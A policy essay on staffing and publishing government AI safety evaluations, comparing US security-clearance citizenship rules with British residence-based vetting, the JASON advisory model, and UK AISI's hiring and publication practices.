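NSPM-11 leaves some room for public versions of the tests for AI used in national security. It gave the Pentagon, the NSA and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days to develop standard testing methods. Crowell & Moring reports that the methods must account for classification levels, and that the White House will review them before publication "where appropriate". Officials could publish the methods and keep particular questions secret, or they could publish nothing.

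In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* (Nguyen and Horowitz), Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, notes that the Biden administration sent frontier-model testing to a civilian standards body, while the new memorandum brings it inside the national security agencies. He wants Congress to fund talent, computing power and independent evaluation. That money would help most where uncleared people can do the evaluation. If the work is classified, a university could receive a large grant and still have few people cleared to do it.

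### JASON as a precedent

JASON, a group of academic scientists that has advised the Pentagon since about 1960, is the best American example of clearing outside experts in advance. A few dozen members, most of them university professors with clearances, spend part of each summer on questions from government agencies. They return to their universities in the autumn, so no agency has to match their salaries for a whole year. The group also chooses its own new members, which makes it harder for an agency to fill it with people who will agree with the agency.

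JASON has lost sponsors because of that independence. In 2002 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, stopped funding the group after it refused to admit people the agency had picked, and another Pentagon office took it on. In 2019 the Pentagon decided not to renew its contract. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) became its sponsor within weeks, and the group survived. A panel of AI advisers would be more secure if several agencies funded it from the start, because a single official could not shut it down.

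Membership in JASON has not kept scientists from speaking publicly. The group has published unclassified reports, including one on AI for the Pentagon in 2017. Its 2019 report for the National Science Foundation, on foreign influence in research, defended keeping fundamental research open. These reports are good evidence that cleared advisers can take part in public debate about policy, though they still cannot discuss classified findings.

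The JASON arrangement would suit academic AI researchers better than lab staff. Professors who study how to test AI models have free summers and usually own no shares in OpenAI. But they may never have used an unreleased model, whereas JASON's early physicists included some of the people who knew nuclear weapons best. A small panel could review the government's tests and point out bad ones, but it could not run every test on every new model. Non-citizens would still be excluded from the classified work.

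### Vetting by residence in Britain

Britain's main vetting levels normally require a minimum period of residence in the country. The Counter-Terrorist Check requires three years. Security Check, for regular access to Secret material, requires five, and Developed Vetting, for regular access to Top Secret material, requires ten. Sponsors and vetting officials can sometimes accept less if they can check the person's history in other ways. These levels do not generally require British citizenship, but the government reserves some jobs and information for British nationals.

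The residency rule exists because investigators need records and people they can question, and these are easier to reach if the applicant has spent the past five years in the UK. The United States applies the same reasoning to a Limited Access Authorization (LAA), for which investigators must be able to examine ten years of the applicant's life. A full US clearance also requires citizenship, which shows legal allegiance but not how much investigators can find out about the applicant.

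The two rules exclude different people. The table shows which of four researchers could apply for a clearance if the United States adopted the normal British residence periods. It does not show who would pass.

| Researcher | US clearance today | Five-year residence rule | Ten-year residence rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian citizen finishing a seven-year US doctorate | No | Yes | No |
| Chinese green-card holder, 11 years in the country | No | Yes | Yes |
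| Naturalised citizen, 14 years in the country | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| US-born citizen, back last year after six years in Zurich | Yes | Not normally | Not normally |

The biggest change would be for recent graduates. A foreign student who spent seven years in graduate school in the United States could apply for a Secret-level clearance as soon as she graduated. Under the citizenship rule, she might wait another five years or more. Under a ten-year rule for Top Secret, she would wait about three years after graduating.

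### How UK AISI hires and publishes

UK AISI does not require every recruit to have a full clearance. Its job notices have required recruits to pass the baseline check, which covers identity, right to work, recent employment and criminal record, before they start. The notices have also stated a strong preference for people who could pass the Counter-Terrorist Check, and said that advertisements would specify any higher level a job needed. A researcher arriving from Toronto would not normally meet the Counter-Terrorist Check's three-year residence period, but she would not automatically be ruled out, because passing that check is a preference.

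The notices have also encouraged people of any nationality to apply, even if they do not meet the civil service's usual nationality rules. Geoffrey Irving, an American who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, joined in 2024 and became the institute's chief scientist. He is only one example, and the institute does not appear to publish its staff's nationalities or how many hold each level of vetting, so it is unclear how often it has turned away good researchers because they had not lived in Britain long enough.

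Britain also aims to vet people quickly. Its vetting agency has worked to targets of about 25 working days for Security Check and 95 for Developed Vetting, or roughly 35 and 133 calendar days, against averages of 197 and 243 days for American contractors' employees. But the British figures are targets rather than averages, and the agency missed them badly after the pandemic. They also leave out time spent finding a sponsor or filling in forms. The wait for Secret-level work seems shorter in Britain, but these figures are poor evidence of how much shorter.

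The institute publishes a good deal even though some of its staff have access to secrets. It does this by separating a test's results from its contents. In its first published evaluations, in 2024, it reported how several models performed on dangerous tasks without naming the models or releasing the most sensitive questions. It later named the models in some reports, and it has publicly released its testing software, Inspect. Its July 2026 assessment of Kimi K3, published with CAISI, followed a similar pattern.

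UK AISI can publish test results because much of what it tests is not a government secret. The model belongs to a company, and the institute's own scientists can write the tests from open scientific literature. Classified information may help them choose what to look for, but the published results need not reveal it. Readers still have to trust the institute's account of any questions it withholds, so publishing results only partly answers the objection that outsiders cannot check secret tests.

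### How much of this would work in the United States

The president could change the citizenship rule without Congress, because it comes from an executive order, but would also have to address the separate restrictions on intelligence and nuclear weapons data. The political obstacle is larger, because the senators who want to keep Chinese nationals out of the national laboratories would probably oppose making any of them eligible for clearances. A president might find it easier to start with citizens of close allies, whom some export rules already favor.

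Opening clearances to long-term residents could change a testing team considerably. Suppose a lab has 100 researchers, 50 of them citizens and 30 of them noncitizens who have lived in the United States for at least five years. Under the present rule, only the 50 citizens would be eligible to apply for a Secret clearance. If the 30 long-term residents were also eligible, the total would be 80. If 70 percent of those eligible were willing to be vetted, the number of applicants would rise from 35 to 56. The chance that four particular specialists were all eligible would rise from 6 percent to 41 percent, assuming that eligibility had nothing to do with specialty.

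Those numbers overstate the reform's benefits, because people with parents or long careers abroad would still face hard questions about foreign influence. If adjudicators denied clearances to most of the newly eligible people, the reform would mainly lengthen the queue.

Also, most federal civil service jobs are open only to citizens, so CAISI could not match UK AISI's job notices just by rewriting its own. It could bring in non-citizens through contracts or university partnerships, or Congress could create an exception for technical staff. Either way, non-citizens would be limited to unclassified work until the clearance rules changed too.

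UK AISI has about eight times CAISI's budget, so its larger output does not show that its vetting rules are better. British openness also depends on American decisions, because another export order like the one in June could cut UK AISI off from American models.

UK AISI's way of publishing is probably the easiest part of the British approach to copy. CAISI's testers already do unclassified work on many models and needed no new law or clearance to report on Kimi K3. If the administration allowed it, they could publish similar findings on American models, leaving out the prompts and attack methods. Universities and nonprofits could then run their own tests to check at least some of the government's conclusions, regardless of their researchers' citizenship.
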